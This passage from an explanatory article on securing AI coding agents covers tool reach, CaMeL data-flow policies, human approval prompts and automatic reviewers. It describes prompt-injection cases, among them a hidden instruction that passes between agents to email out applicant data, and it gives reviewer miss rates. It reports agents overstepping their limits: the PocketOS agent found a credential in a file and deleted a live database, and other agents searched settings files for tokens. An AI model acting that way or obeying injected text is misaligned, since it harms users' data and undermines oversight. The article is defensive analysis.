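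reach(*t*) = *D*(*t*) ∪ reach(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ reach(*t*ₙ).

A shell can start almost any program on the computer, so its reach is very large.

Takashita had a commercial coding agent list all 143 tools available to it in one session and sort them into 10 classes of effect. For each class, he then worked out whether the effect would remain possible without any of the tools that offered it, apart from the shell. Five classes remained:

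- writing files
- starting processes
- reaching the network
- changing the code repository
- reading secrets such as passwords (which only the shell had offered anyway)

The other five were changing an outside service, publishing, contacting a person, starting another agent, and scheduling an action for later. Removing the named tools blocked these, but only because the shell had no credentials for them. At PocketOS, the agent found the credential it lacked in a file, so this protection depends on how carefully the firm stores its credentials.

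This inventory covers one session, and the agent sorted the tools based on their descriptions. Nobody tried to produce the effects. The inventory also left out any permission prompts that might have stopped individual calls.

In a related test, Takashita compared the two approaches more directly on ordinary code. He planted eight forbidden paths in a trading application, such as a chat function that placed orders through a helper. A search for forbidden names caught two, while a check that followed every path from each starting point to a forbidden action caught all eight. Because he had written both the application and the checker, he then tried the checker on a second program. It reported that three functions could reach a dangerous action, but 11 could, because it didn't recognize some kinds of call that the first program had never used. Following paths is better than searching for names,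 but it works only if the check covers every way one part of a program can start another.

### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

Even a correct list of permissions doesn't distinguish between runs that make the same calls with different data. For example, an agent leaked a private key by copying a settings file into a project and then publishing the project, though each call was harmless on its own.

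Adam and colleagues tested this with two versions of the job, one where the file held a key and one where it held only a harmless debugging setting. They made similar pairs for two other jobs. A sandbox with fixed rules treated both versions of each job the same way, so it was wrong once in every pair. A prototype with a separate rule for each call handled all six versions correctly. When the file held a key, it could hide that file from the publishing command and let the rest of the project through. The test shows that software can enforce such rules, but the researchers supplied the right rule for each call themselves, so it doesn't show whether software can work out the rules.

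### Rules that follow the data

Attaching rules to data is one way to avoid writing a rule for each call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how they divide the work. A privileged model plans the job from the user's request, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter tracks where every value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call.

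Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent to send Ana a summary of her latest support request. The privileged model writes a short program:

1. `request = find_latest_request("Ana Ruiz")`
2. `summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this", request)`
3. `send_message("Ana Ruiz", summary)`

If the support request contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the program does not send the email, because it has no step for doing so and the model that wrote the program never reads the request. The instruction can still corrupt the summary. If the program took the recipient's address from the request, an attacker could change it, so the interpreter also needs a policy on who may receive which data.

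For the leaked key, the policy could forbid sending anything from a private settings file to a public site. This is hard to apply because Git reads the file from the disk, not from the interpreter's program, so the label has to stay with the file. Adam and colleagues point out that systems of this kind need a hand-written specification for every outside tool, and that such specifications are hard to keep current.

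*Open Challenges* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on a benchmark called AgentDojo with comparable task performance. A newer paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger drop in performance. It tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks, with five models. Putting each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had turned all policies off, so these figures don't include any refusals by policies. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before seeing any results. The researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool's description, and many real tools don't provide that information.

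They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass messages to each other. In one example, an orchestrating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, had them summarized, and asked a third agent to send the summary to Julie. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the data to the outside address. All three agents were following CaMeL's rules. The proposed successor, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. This lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

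On attacks, with 949 attempts per model, the averages were:

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 gained no measurable benefit from the protection on this benchmark and completed fewer tasks with it. The protection may still be useful, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed and other researchers have broken every leading model with attacks adapted to that model. But a firm with a strong model would give up a known share of its completed work for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

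Other systems track data differently. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Fides labels data for both secrecy and trustworthiness, and NeuroTaint tries to trace the influence of untrusted data through the language model itself.

### What a reviewer needs to see

If no rule settles a case, the harness can ask a person. A prompt for the PocketOS deletion might have shown the `curl` command with a volume number that begins `3d2c42fb`, and few people would have recognized that volume as the live database's. (Crane's account doesn't mention a prompt.) A more useful prompt would read, "Delete the storage behind the live PocketOS database. Its backups will go too, and you can't undo this. You asked for a routine task in the test environment." The facts in such a prompt should come from Railway or ordinary code. The agent had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment,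 so a prompt in its own words would probably have repeated the mistake.

Poor approval prompts have contributed to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving whatever that script contains.

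In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and whether the user intended it or merely gave the agent enough access to do it. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, since the person may have kept approving out of fatigue. A refusal may mean "not this file" or "stop trying to solve it this way", and the agent needs to distinguish them.

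### How often people catch a dangerous action

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how closely people check these prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

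These testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may do better on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts. But the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction to be reassuring.

Reviewers in an independent study were more alert than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. They had good reason to stay alert, with so many bad actions in a short session, whereas Anthropic's testers met one after a series of routine requests.

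Yan's main finding was that people who wrote their own rules in advance saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, when they had less time to make them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

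People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. It would make sense for the small firm to handle routine calls with rules and prompt a person only for a few important ones, such as a refund above $500.

### Automatic reviewers

The makers of coding agents increasingly use a second model to answer permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. It doesn't review harmless actions, such as reading files, or edits inside the project folder. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve, or the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer starts with a quick check that errs on the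 side of blocking. If this check flags the action, the reviewer reasons through the case before deciding. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer approach. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
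| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history.

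Suppose 10 in 10,000 calls are dangerous. At these rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them, let two through, and block about 40 harmless calls. The false alarms are tolerable because each usually requires only one retry, but whether the two missed calls are acceptable depends on what the agent's credentials allow.

Anthropic designed the reviewer to block behaviors such as an agent searching through settings files for other tokens after a login error, which closely resembles the PocketOS case. Anthropic had described this kind of overeagerness in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

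In the test with paid testers, a later version of the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved. It missed six that a person had caught. The evaluator Apollo Research also tried attacks designed to get past the reviewer. It missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

Another favorable result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With the reviewer on, all 720 attempts to plant instructions failed against each of three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the reviewer, so the models themselves account for most of the result. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time without OpenAI's reviewer and 5.83% of the time with it. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

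OpenAI reports an approval rate of about 99% for its reviewer. This rate measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

Anthropic has made automatic review the default for most Claude Code users, but it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its testers caught few dangerous commands, so that advice will help only if people get few prompts and have time to read them.

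### What developers do now

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their reported safeguards were:

| Safeguard | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Limits on the agent's access | 53% |
| Extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
| Logging or auditing the agent's actions | 20% |

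The most common safeguard therefore relies on human attention, and 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. 21% said this of requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, and 36% of internet access and connected tools. Developers who carefully review the agent's code were only slightly less likely to approve at least one kind of action this way (61%, against 67% of the others), but reading the finished code won't reveal that the agent deleted a volume or sent out a key while writing it.

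Even among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, so the exact shares may not hold for developers in general.

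Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that pre-approve some shell commands. Many of those rules cover every Python or Node program. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules while its automatic reviewer is on, because they would let the most powerful commands skip review.
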